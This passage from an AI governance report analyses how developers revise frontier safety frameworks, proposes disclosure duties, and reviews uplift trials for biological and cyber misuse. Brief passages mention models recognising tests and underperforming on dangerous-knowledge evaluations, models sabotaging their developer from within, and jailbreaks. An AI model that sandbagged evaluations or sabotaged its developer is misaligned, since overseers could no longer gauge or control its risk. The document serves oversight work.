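Of these, the effect on risk is the most useful for a developer to explain and the easiest to avoid explaining. Anthropic addressed the total risk to the world, while Williams and Freund were mainly worried about the risk from Anthropic's own models. Both could be right, since a change could make one company's models more dangerous and still reduce the total risk. A developer should therefore have to explain how a change affects the risk from its own models separately from how it affects the risk from the whole industry.

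The developer can give part of that answer without forecasting, by applying the old and new rules to the models it has already tested and naming any that it would treat differently. In the earlier example, it would have to report that its autumn model, which scored 52, needed strict safeguards under the threshold of 40 but not under the one of 60.

A developer might change a rule without new evidence because it has decided the rule was badly designed, as Karnofsky argued about parts of Anthropic's policy. The law should accept that reason if the developer states it plainly. Otherwise, developers will look for a study to cite to justify the change.

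### A sample entry

The sample entry below describes a real change from version 2.2 to version 3.0, using wording from Zhu and Anthropic. An actual entry would quote both passages in full.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | When Anthropic must carry out a comprehensive assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities |
| Old text | When the model is ahead by "4x or more in Effective Compute", or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
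| New text | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", with an extra discussion when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable |
| What changed | Threshold or trigger |
| Direction | Weakened: a fixed increase in effective compute no longer triggers an assessment |
| Evidence | *Anthropic to supply* |
| Alternatives | *Anthropic to supply, including why it did not keep the fourfold trigger alongside the new reports* |
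| Effect on risk | A model that reached the fourfold mark two months after the last assessment would have needed a new one. Anthropic may now wait up to six months after its last report, unless it releases the model or decides that internal use poses significant extra risk |
| Compensating measures | The reports cover safeguards as well as capabilities, and include some models that Anthropic uses only internally |
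| Approval | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; *Anthropic to supply the date* |

Anyone with both texts could have filled in most of this table, but only Anthropic can supply the missing evidence, alternatives and date. The announcement included the new reporting schedule, but Zhu found that it did not mention that the company had dropped the compute trigger.

Anthropic has written entries close to this standard before. In October 2024, it recorded that it had extended the time limit for the same assessments from three months to six, and explained that the shorter limit had made teams prioritise frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. The two-sentence entry included the old rule, the new rule and a reason readers could dispute.

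Version 3.0 would have needed 86 entries, but only 56 of the changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and many of those had the same cause. The law could let a company give one reason for a group of changes, provided it lists each change separately. If each entry took 15 minutes, and the 56 changes needed ten shared reasons that took half a day each, one person could complete the whole account in about eight working days. That would have been a small addition to the work, since Anthropic staff had been discussing a policy of this kind since at least January 2025, according to Thomas.

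### Precedents in nuclear and securities law

Operators of US nuclear plants already have to explain changes they make without permission. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, allows an operator to change its plant or procedures without permission unless the change meets one of eight criteria or requires an amendment to the licence's technical specifications. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident and a departure from the approved method of evaluating safety. The second prevents operators from avoiding scrutiny by changing how safety is evaluated.

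When an operator makes a change without permission, it must keep a written evaluation of why it didn't need permission. At least every 24 months, it must also send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a report that briefly describes the changes and summarises the evaluation of each. It must keep records of changes to the plant until its licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

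The NRC's rules on quality assurance are an even closer parallel, because they concern written commitments. The NRC's *Changes to quality assurance program*, which applies to the packaging and transport of radioactive material, requires a company to get approval before making a change that would "reduce commitments". For the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, each change submitted to the NRC must come with a letter that identifies the change, the reason for it and the basis for concluding that the programme still meets the requirements. The letter need not justify corrections to spelling or punctuation. Regulators have therefore long expected companies to say what changed and why, and to judge whether a change reduces a commitment.

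They have also had to define what counts as a reduction. A newer reactor rule in the eCFR allows a company to replace specific job titles with generic ones that "clearly denote the position function". Google DeepMind's replacement of three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" would probably fail that test, because the phrase does not identify which function is responsible.

The nuclear rules can't simply be copied. A nuclear operator starts from a safety analysis that it submitted to the NRC for its licence, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks and have no licence. A report every 24 months would also be far too slow, given that Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

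Nuclear companies have complained about the burden too. In 1995, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to let plants make a broader range of quality-assurance changes without prior approval, according to the NRC (1999). The NRC responded by defining six types of change as administrative and routine. The institute's request concerned prior approval, which a duty to list changes would not require. The case still supports exempting routine edits from that duty, and AI developers could show those edits only in the redline.

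Securities law offers a better model for timing. Under Item 5.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K, a listed company must disclose amendments to the code of ethics that covers its chief executive and senior finance officers. It has four business days to file the form or post the disclosure on its website, whereas SB 53 gives developers 30 days. However, the company only has to describe the amendment briefly, so the rule is a precedent for fast disclosure but not for requiring detailed reasons.

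The same rule covers waivers, which are decisions to excuse an officer from part of the code. Otherwise, a company could publish a strict code and quietly exempt the people it was written for. An AI developer could similarly leave its framework unchanged but make an exception for one model. A list of changes to the text would not show this, so the law should also require developers to disclose exceptions.

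### How to word the duty

A drafter could require a developer to publish the following on or before the day a change takes effect:

1. the full new text, with a redline against the previous version, for the framework and every companion document
2. a list of all material changes that quotes the old and new text and marks each change as strengthened, weakened, mixed, removed, moved or added
3. a reason containing the five elements above for every commitment that the developer has weakened, removed or moved, including mixed changes
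4. any exception it has made to the framework without changing the text
5. a statement by a named executive that the list is complete

The deadline should be manageable, since Anthropic already promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before its effective date. A developer that urgently needs to tighten a safeguard should be able to do so at once and publish the list of changes within four business days.

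The statement of completeness matters because developers will sometimes miss a change. Without it, readers can't tell whether a company considered an unlisted change immaterial or overlooked it. The statement also gives an official who finds an omission a specific claim to question and a specific person to contact.

An objection that is harder to answer is that the duty would discourage useful updates. If every weakened commitment brings bad press, a company may keep a rule that no longer works, or save its changes for one large revision in which each gets less attention. Karnofsky made a related complaint about the reaction to version 3.0. He wanted people to judge changes on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong.

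That is a good standard, but readers can't apply it to changes they haven't seen. The law would discourage sensible changes less if it stated that weakening a commitment is not in itself a violation, and if it required full reasons only where protection may have fallen. Some companies would probably still delay a few sensible changes. An authority could watch for this by tracking how often each developer revises its framework and how many changes it makes at once, starting before the duty takes effect.

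## Judge whether a revision strengthens or weakens protection

An official who has a full list of changes and the reasons for them still has to decide whether a revision leaves people better or worse protected. In Zhu's count, about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, but a count like this can't settle the question because it gives every change equal weight.

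Companies may also do less, or more, than they promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. If xAI had deleted that commitment the day before the release, the framework would have become weaker, but the public would have received the same information.

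Developers are also right to drop some rules. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous level of capability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the requirement with informal estimates. This made the policy weaker on paper, but the company had not known how to follow the rule it removed.

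### Six questions about each important change

An official can ask the following questions, starting with those that need the least evidence:

1. Does the change alter what the company does at a threshold, or when a model reaches one? These rules can decide whether the company releases a dangerous model.
2. Did the company replace a number with a judgement? Outsiders can check a number, but usually only the company can apply a word such as "substantial".
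3. Did the change come shortly before a release that it affects? If so, the authority should ask for evidence that predates the release.
4. Does the new rule depend on what competitors do? If so, protection can fall later without another revision.
5. Did the company add something to make up for the loss? The new measure should address the same risk and bind the company as firmly.
6. Would the old rule have applied to the company's newest model? If so, the revision affects a model that people may already be using.

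An official can usually answer the first four questions from the published texts and dates. Judging compensating measures also requires reading the companion documents, and the last question requires test results that the company may not have published.

A change matters most when the old rule would have restricted the newest model and nothing comparable has replaced it. This holds whatever the other answers are, so the authority shouldn't add the answers up into a score. Sometimes the authority will have to conclude that nobody outside the company can tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens protection. It should then name the missing fact and ask for it.

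### Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research

In September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped both the 2020–2024 baseline and the doubling ("e.g. 2x") from its AI research threshold. The baseline was the firmer detail, because the doubling was only an example. Suppose AI progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 1.5 units in 2025. A model that raised the pace to 2.2 units a year would more than double the old baseline. But if the company measured "historical rates" from 2025 alone, that model would fall short of a doubling, which would require 3 units.

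A smaller edit to the same sentence may matter more. The old threshold, which Zhu reproduces in full, covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of research but had not yet done so would meet only the old threshold.

There is a reasonable case for looking at results. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), Google DeepMind explains that it does not expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Its own rate of progress is therefore useful evidence of what its models can do, and probably easier to observe than their potential. But this evidence arrives only after progress has begun to accelerate, when the safeguards should already be in place.

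Google DeepMind (2025) said the new definitions were meant to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it still applied safeguards before models reached the thresholds. Those earlier safeguards might make up for a later threshold, but under the framework the company applies them "where appropriate", so they are less binding.

An official should record this threshold as weaker and ask how the company's current pace of AI progress compares with the 2020–2024 pace. The answer would show whether the company's newest model would have crossed the old "2x" threshold.

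### What Google DeepMind strengthened in version 3.1

By contrast, Zhu found that Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and made eleven additions. Some of the improvements directly affect what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed conditions for accepting the risk of a model that had reached a critical level, but introduced them with "if, for example", which left the company free to accept the risk on other grounds. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) removes "for example" from that sentence. It also adds lower "tracked" levels for weapons risks and for AI research and misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend), so that assessment and safeguards start earlier. In version 3.0, the company's approach to misalignment was exploratory and included no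 conditions for accepting the risk.

The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. Under version 3.0 of its framework, if a model reached an alert threshold while still far from the critical level, the company might respond with additional assessments. Under version 3.1, it may respond by updating the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but a company could also keep postponing warnings by repeatedly raising it. An authority should therefore ask for a dated record of every alert threshold.

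Version 3.1 looks like an improvement overall, because the company tightened the conditions for releasing its most dangerous models. By Zhu's strict standard, the company's own account of the revision announced eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the six weakened ones. Someone who relied on that account would have got the general direction right but would not have known that any commitments had been weakened.

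### xAI's dishonesty limit

Until June 2026, xAI required a model to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, before deploying it. It then replaced this threshold with general criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Only xAI can apply these criteria, so outsiders can no longer check compliance using a MASK result.

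The old limit was lenient. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 test cases would have passed, and a benchmark for lying is at best a rough guide to catastrophic risk. xAI could have lowered the limit or used a better test, and had said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Instead, the passage that Zhu identifies as the replacement contains no number.

xAI gave no reason for the change. The new wording resembles that of the EU's code of practice, so the company may simply have been aligning its text with the code. But the AI Office could still ask xAI for the measurable risk tiers that the code requires.

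The practical effect of dropping the limit depends on the dishonesty rate of xAI's newest model on MASK. If the rate is 30%, the change affected no decision about that model, but at 55% the old rule would have blocked its deployment. An authority should require xAI to report this rate.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The thresholds were only a draft, and xAI may have decided that they were too low. But since they would have applied to a model already on the market, xAI should have had to explain why it dropped them.

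### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under that standard.

The standard is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It defines sophistication by access instead of skill, so an employee who has access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated.

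The company gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that require the standard. For chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly concerned that many people might use a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

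These arguments have limits. The size of the exclusion depends on how many employees can request access, and Anthropic gave no number in the policy. The standard must still stop organised crime groups, but criminals who took over such an employee's account would have the same access. Theft also matters more as models become more valuable, because a stolen model could spread to people who would remove its safeguards.

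The timing matters because Claude Opus 4 had to meet the standard. Anthropic said it was applying ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not determined whether the model required them. But its policy required them for any model it could not show was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic's security fell short, the policy required interim measures that gave the same level of assurance or, failing that, stronger restrictions on the model.

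The change therefore made no immediate difference if Anthropic already met the old standard, but may have spared it those measures if it did not. In its announcement, the company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Both make theft by insiders harder and partly compensate for the exclusion. The company did not say there whether its controls would have met the old standard.

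Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped another commitment that would have applied to Claude Opus 4. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into these levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic weakened the security standard and disclosed the change with a redline and reasons, although it called the revision minor. When it later announced version 3.0, the company said that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving those safeguards since May 2025. None of this shows whether Anthropic met the old standard before the change. An authority could find out by requesting the last internal security assessment from before 14 May.

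### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers judge their models partly by what others have released. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind assessed its critical levels relative to "widely available" models, and that Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Thresholds like these can loosen without any change to the text, so an official comparing two versions of the framework would not see it. Once a rival releases an unprotected model with the same ability, later models with that ability no longer enable anything unique.

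Competitors can also affect what a company does after a model crosses a threshold. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it could consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company wrote, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0, and the company kept the provision in version 3.1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

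The case for these clauses is that a careful company achieves little by withholding help that attackers can get elsewhere. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which has noted that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors have weaker safeguards.

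But every company can use the same argument. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 when three companies all have strong safeguards. The first company to drop them raises the risk to 10 in 1,000, because attackers then have a model they can use. The second raises it to 11 and the third to 12. The second and third can each truthfully say they added very little risk. The first now has little reason to restore its safeguards, since doing so alone would only reduce the risk from 12 to 11. All three would have to restore their safeguards together to bring the risk back to 1 in 1,000.

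An authority can't solve that problem by reading frameworks, but it can find out when companies rely on these clauses. A developer that relies on one should have to name the competing model, give its evidence that the two models are comparable, and state which safeguards it would otherwise have used. It should also have to reconsider the decision if the competitor adds safeguards. With reports from several companies, the authority could see whether they were citing one another.

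### What the SaferAI scores measure

The six questions apply to individual changes. The most detailed assessment of whole frameworks is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

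Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. To see what was feasible, the researchers combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into one hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, especially on governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. The combined score for risk analysis was 39%, which suggests that parts of the method for analyzing risk may not exist yet.

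| Developer | Overall score | Newer versions by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Five, February to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 33% | None |
| G42 | 24% | None |
| Meta | 21% | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 18% | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 18% | None |
| xAI | 16% | December 2025 and June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | None |
| Magic | 11% | None |
| Naver | 10% | July 2026 |
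| Cohere | 8% | None |

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42's score is too high.

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points on some criteria. xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in August 2025 it wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would use to monitor released models, including misuse incidents and continued testing, then replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". The researchers found no clear justification for such changes.

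They also found that no company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. This makes revisions harder to judge. If a company had stated a maximum probability of a given harm, an official could ask whether a new threshold still kept the risk below it. Without that maximum, the official can only compare the new threshold with the old one, which may have been wrong.

The scores measure documents, so they may be too low for a company with good internal practices and a brief framework, and too high for one that ignores its promises. They also reflect the presence of a commitment more than its quality. The developer in the earlier example could raise its threshold from 40 to 60 and keep the same score for having a clearly defined threshold, even though the safeguards would not apply to its autumn model.

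An overall score can rise while an important protection gets weaker. If governance and risk treatment each count for a quarter of the total, a revision that raises a company's governance score from 20% to 40% adds 5 points, and a drop in its risk treatment score from 40% to 25% subtracts 3.75. The company would appear to have improved by 1.25 points, but it might have described its committees in more detail while loosening its rules on release.

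Six of the twelve scores are for framework versions that the companies have since replaced. Anthropic's 34%, for instance, is for version 2.2, the last version with the pause commitment. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and rescore the framework after each revision.

An authority can assess a revision without repeating the whole study. When a company revised its framework during the assessment, Stelling and colleagues rescored only the affected criteria, then checked the other companies' scores for consistency. An authority could do the same, keeping the criteria fixed and publishing the old and new scores for each of the four areas. It should also publish its answers to the six questions, so that readers can see if the rule on release has weakened even when the overall score has improved.

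## Measure how much a model helps someone cause harm

To find out whether an old threshold would have restricted a new model, an official needs a measurement of what the model can do. For weapons thresholds, this is usually uplift, which is how much the model helps someone cause harm. Researchers usually compare a group that has the model with a group that doesn't, instead of testing the same people twice, because people who have already tried a task without the model have learned from the attempt.

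### Absolute and relative uplift

There are two ways to express the difference between the groups:

- absolute uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it
- relative uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

Relative and absolute uplift can give very different impressions. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3% on a hard task and from 50% to 70% on an easier one. Relative uplift is higher on the hard task (3 versus 1.4), but absolute uplift is higher on the easier one (20 percentage points versus 2). If 1,000 people tried each task, the model would add 20 successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one. An authority should therefore ask for the success rates with and without the model, from which it can calculate either figure.

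In one laboratory task in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices had to keep a culture of cells alive and growing. Of the 77 novices who could use AI models, 53 succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 who had only the internet (55.3%). Absolute uplift was 13.6 percentage points and relative uplift was 1.25.

A different set of novices would have produced a different result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of uplifts that are reasonably compatible with the data. A standard approximation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

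- standard error = √(0.688 × 0.312 ÷ 77 + 0.553 × 0.447 ÷ 76) = 0.078, or 7.8 points
- 95% interval = 13.6 ± 1.96 × 7.8, or about −2 to 29 points

Because this interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. The models may still have helped, since the same data are compatible with an uplift of almost 29 points. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many novices, or roughly 600.

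### How the comparison group changes the answer

The developer in the earlier example scores novices from 0 to 100, so uplift here is the difference between two scores. Novices score 52 with its autumn model. Suppose they score 4 with no tools, 10 with internet search and 35 with the spring model.

| What the comparison group can use | Its score | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
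| No tools | 4 | 48 points | 13 |
| Internet search | 10 | 42 points | 5.2 |
| The spring model | 35 | 17 points | 1.5 |

The first comparison exaggerates the danger, because almost any attacker can use a search engine. The second shows how much the model adds to ordinary research. The third shows what the new release adds to the AI that people already have, but only if attackers can get the same help from the spring model despite its safeguards.

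A developer that always compares a new model with its previous one can also miss a large total increase. Suppose its limit is 20 points of uplift, and novices score 10 with internet search, 20 with its first model, 35 with the spring model and 52 with the autumn model. The three releases add 10, 15 and 17 points, so each stays under the limit even though together they add 42.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic gives an example in a footnote to its higher biological threshold, where the baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. An authority could ask for results measured against both a fixed baseline like this one and the best model that attackers can already use without safeguards.

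Keeping AI out of a comparison group is getting harder because search engines now include it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions. In a trial with more such use, the measured uplift would probably be too low.

### What each kind of evidence can support

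Developers usually combine trials with expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and with tests that need no human participants.

| Evidence | Method | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the model | An estimate of uplift and its uncertainty | Slow, expensive and often too small |
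| Expert red-teaming | Specialists probe the model and rate its help | A finding that the model can give a certain kind of help, or makes certain errors | Few experts, who may disagree, and usually no comparison group |
| Automated question set | The model answers fixed questions | With a low score, an argument that the model lacks important knowledge | A high score doesn't show that a person could use the answers |
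| Simulated task | The model carries out a long task on a computer | A finding about what the model can do by itself | Leaves out physical work, and depends on the tools and time allowed |

Only the randomised trial measures uplift directly. The trial assigns people by chance to work with or without the model, because people who chose to use it might be more able or motivated than those who didn't. But a trial takes months, while a developer can run a question set on every new version of a model.

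### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work of this kind. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants had an equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

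The main outcome was whether a novice completed all three core tasks, which together model the process of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. Relative uplift was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

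The other results suggest a modest benefit. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which suggests that AI helped people start and make progress even if it didn't help them finish.

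The trial may understate what a determined person could have achieved with the same models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

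The results are also weak evidence about current models. When the trial began, participants had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and each developer has since released several more capable models. Even for those older models, the trial could not rule out that access doubled the success rate. An official should not accept the trial as evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe, but it does give good reason to doubt that high scores on biology questions translate directly into practical success.

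### Trials on screens, plans and networks

Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used much the same generation of models but got a very different result. It gave 57 novices biology questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

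The two studies' results probably differ mainly because the tasks were different. A model can answer a question on a screen almost by itself, but it can't handle a pipette. An official who read only the study by Zhang and colleagues would conclude that AI had transformed what novices can do, while one who read only the laboratory trial would conclude that it had changed little. Both results could be correct for the ability each study measured. A threshold should therefore specify whether it concerns knowledge, planning or practical success.

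A cyberattack takes place entirely on a computer, so a trial can come closer to the real activity. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and randomly chose one from each pair to use an AI coding tool. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The average score was 66 with AI and 27 without it.

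The difference was even clearer in how far participants got. Thirteen of the 20 with AI reached the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. That is an absolute uplift of 50 percentage points, with a rough interval of 24 to 76 ignoring the pairing. An effect this large can be clear even in a small trial. The researchers chose a model partly because it would do such work without frequent interruptions, so the trial did not test the strongest AI available.

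Yu and colleagues also ran the AI tool once without a person. It scored 76, higher than the average for people using it, but did not reach the internal network. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. Comparing groups of people would miss this danger, so developers should also report what the model can do alone.

### From results to a threshold decision

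Amazon's approach shows how a developer can set its decision rule in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, describes a test of an unreleased model with 527 participants who had little or no relevant training. The participants wrote plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used only a search engine, some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then used the model to revise it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

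The researchers counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The improvement had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological results met these criteria. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer met the criteria.

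The comparison group made a large difference to this decision. Experts also rated whether the model's instructions reached expert level, and between 19% and 69% did, depending on the field. The researchers had set a threshold of 10%, so on that measure alone the model would have raised concern in all four fields.

However, a rule that requires statistical significance is better at preventing false alarms than at preventing missed dangers. Under this rule, the cell-culture result from the laboratory trial would be judged "no material uplift", because its uplift of 13.6 points is large enough to count but not statistically significant. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that the whole interval lies below a limit. With a limit of 20 points, the cell-culture result would fail, because its interval extends to 29.

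For catastrophic harms, the stricter rule seems better, since a developer could otherwise pass by running a trial too small to find anything. But developers would need larger, more expensive trials, and some would restrict harmless models, which would make legitimate biology research harder.

Anthropic has applied something like the stricter rule to its lower biological threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model could give this much help, so it applied stricter safeguards. It has since treated more capable models the same way.

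The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the model's *System Card* (2026) reports several kinds of evidence on the two thresholds.

| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22 |
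| Two long simulated virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Experts' ratings of uplift, from 0 to 4 | Biologists' median was 2; two chemists compared the model with a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0; nobody gave it 4 |
| Planning exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist teams |

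Anthropic treated the lower threshold as met, although it said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one, because the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

That judgement is plausible, but it depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts. The planning exercise does not clearly contradict it. The model helped generalists almost match specialists, but the specialists weren't necessarily world-leading, and the task was defensive. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, which is useful testimony but not a substitute for a comparison group.

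Whether a model crosses a threshold depends as much on the threshold's wording as on the evidence. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Mythos 5, in June, it said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which requires a model to replace a scarce expert rather than just help a team. The company called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It had revised the threshold on 26 May, so an official should ask whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier version.

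The decision on Mythos 5.1 may have made little practical difference. Anthropic gave the general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, the same expanded biological safeguards as its predecessor. The main protection planned in Anthropic's policy for models above the higher threshold is extending its existing safeguards to more uses, which it had already begun to do. Adding safeguards early is good for safety, but it can leave authorities with less information. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the necessary safeguards.

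OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do, so the company's September decision on Astra did not depend on uplift in the same way and did not require comparing groups of people.

### Why a single result can mislead

Trials can be out of date by the time they finish, as Anthropic acknowledged in February. Hong and colleagues held their last session in August 2025 and published their results in February 2026. If they had started the same trial when Mythos 5.1 was released, the laboratory work would have ended in late October, and at the same pace the results would appear in April 2027. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. Testing a model before release, as Amazon did, avoids some of this delay. An authority could also require quick tests for every release and a full trial at regular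 intervals.

The quick tests are also limited, because many of them are now too easy for the best models. On the virology questions, Opus 5 scored 0.55, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, all far above the expert average. On an older version of the same test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5. Scores like these don't reliably show which model is more capable.

A model can also score low because the test failed to bring out its full ability. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the scores of Mythos 5.1 on some tests, so it used an earlier version without the usual safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions. In trials with people, the results also depend on how well the participants use the model. A developer should therefore report which version it tested, how much training the participants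 had and how it handled refusals.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report discusses this for models that pursue unintended goals, but if a model gives worse answers when it detects a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer will also underestimate how much it could help an attacker.

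Finally, a statement that a model has not reached a threshold doesn't show how close it came. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which covers the next release, quotes Anthropic's graders, who estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Both figures are estimates, since no team did the work without a model, but the verdict stayed the same even though the figure rose by almost 80%. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

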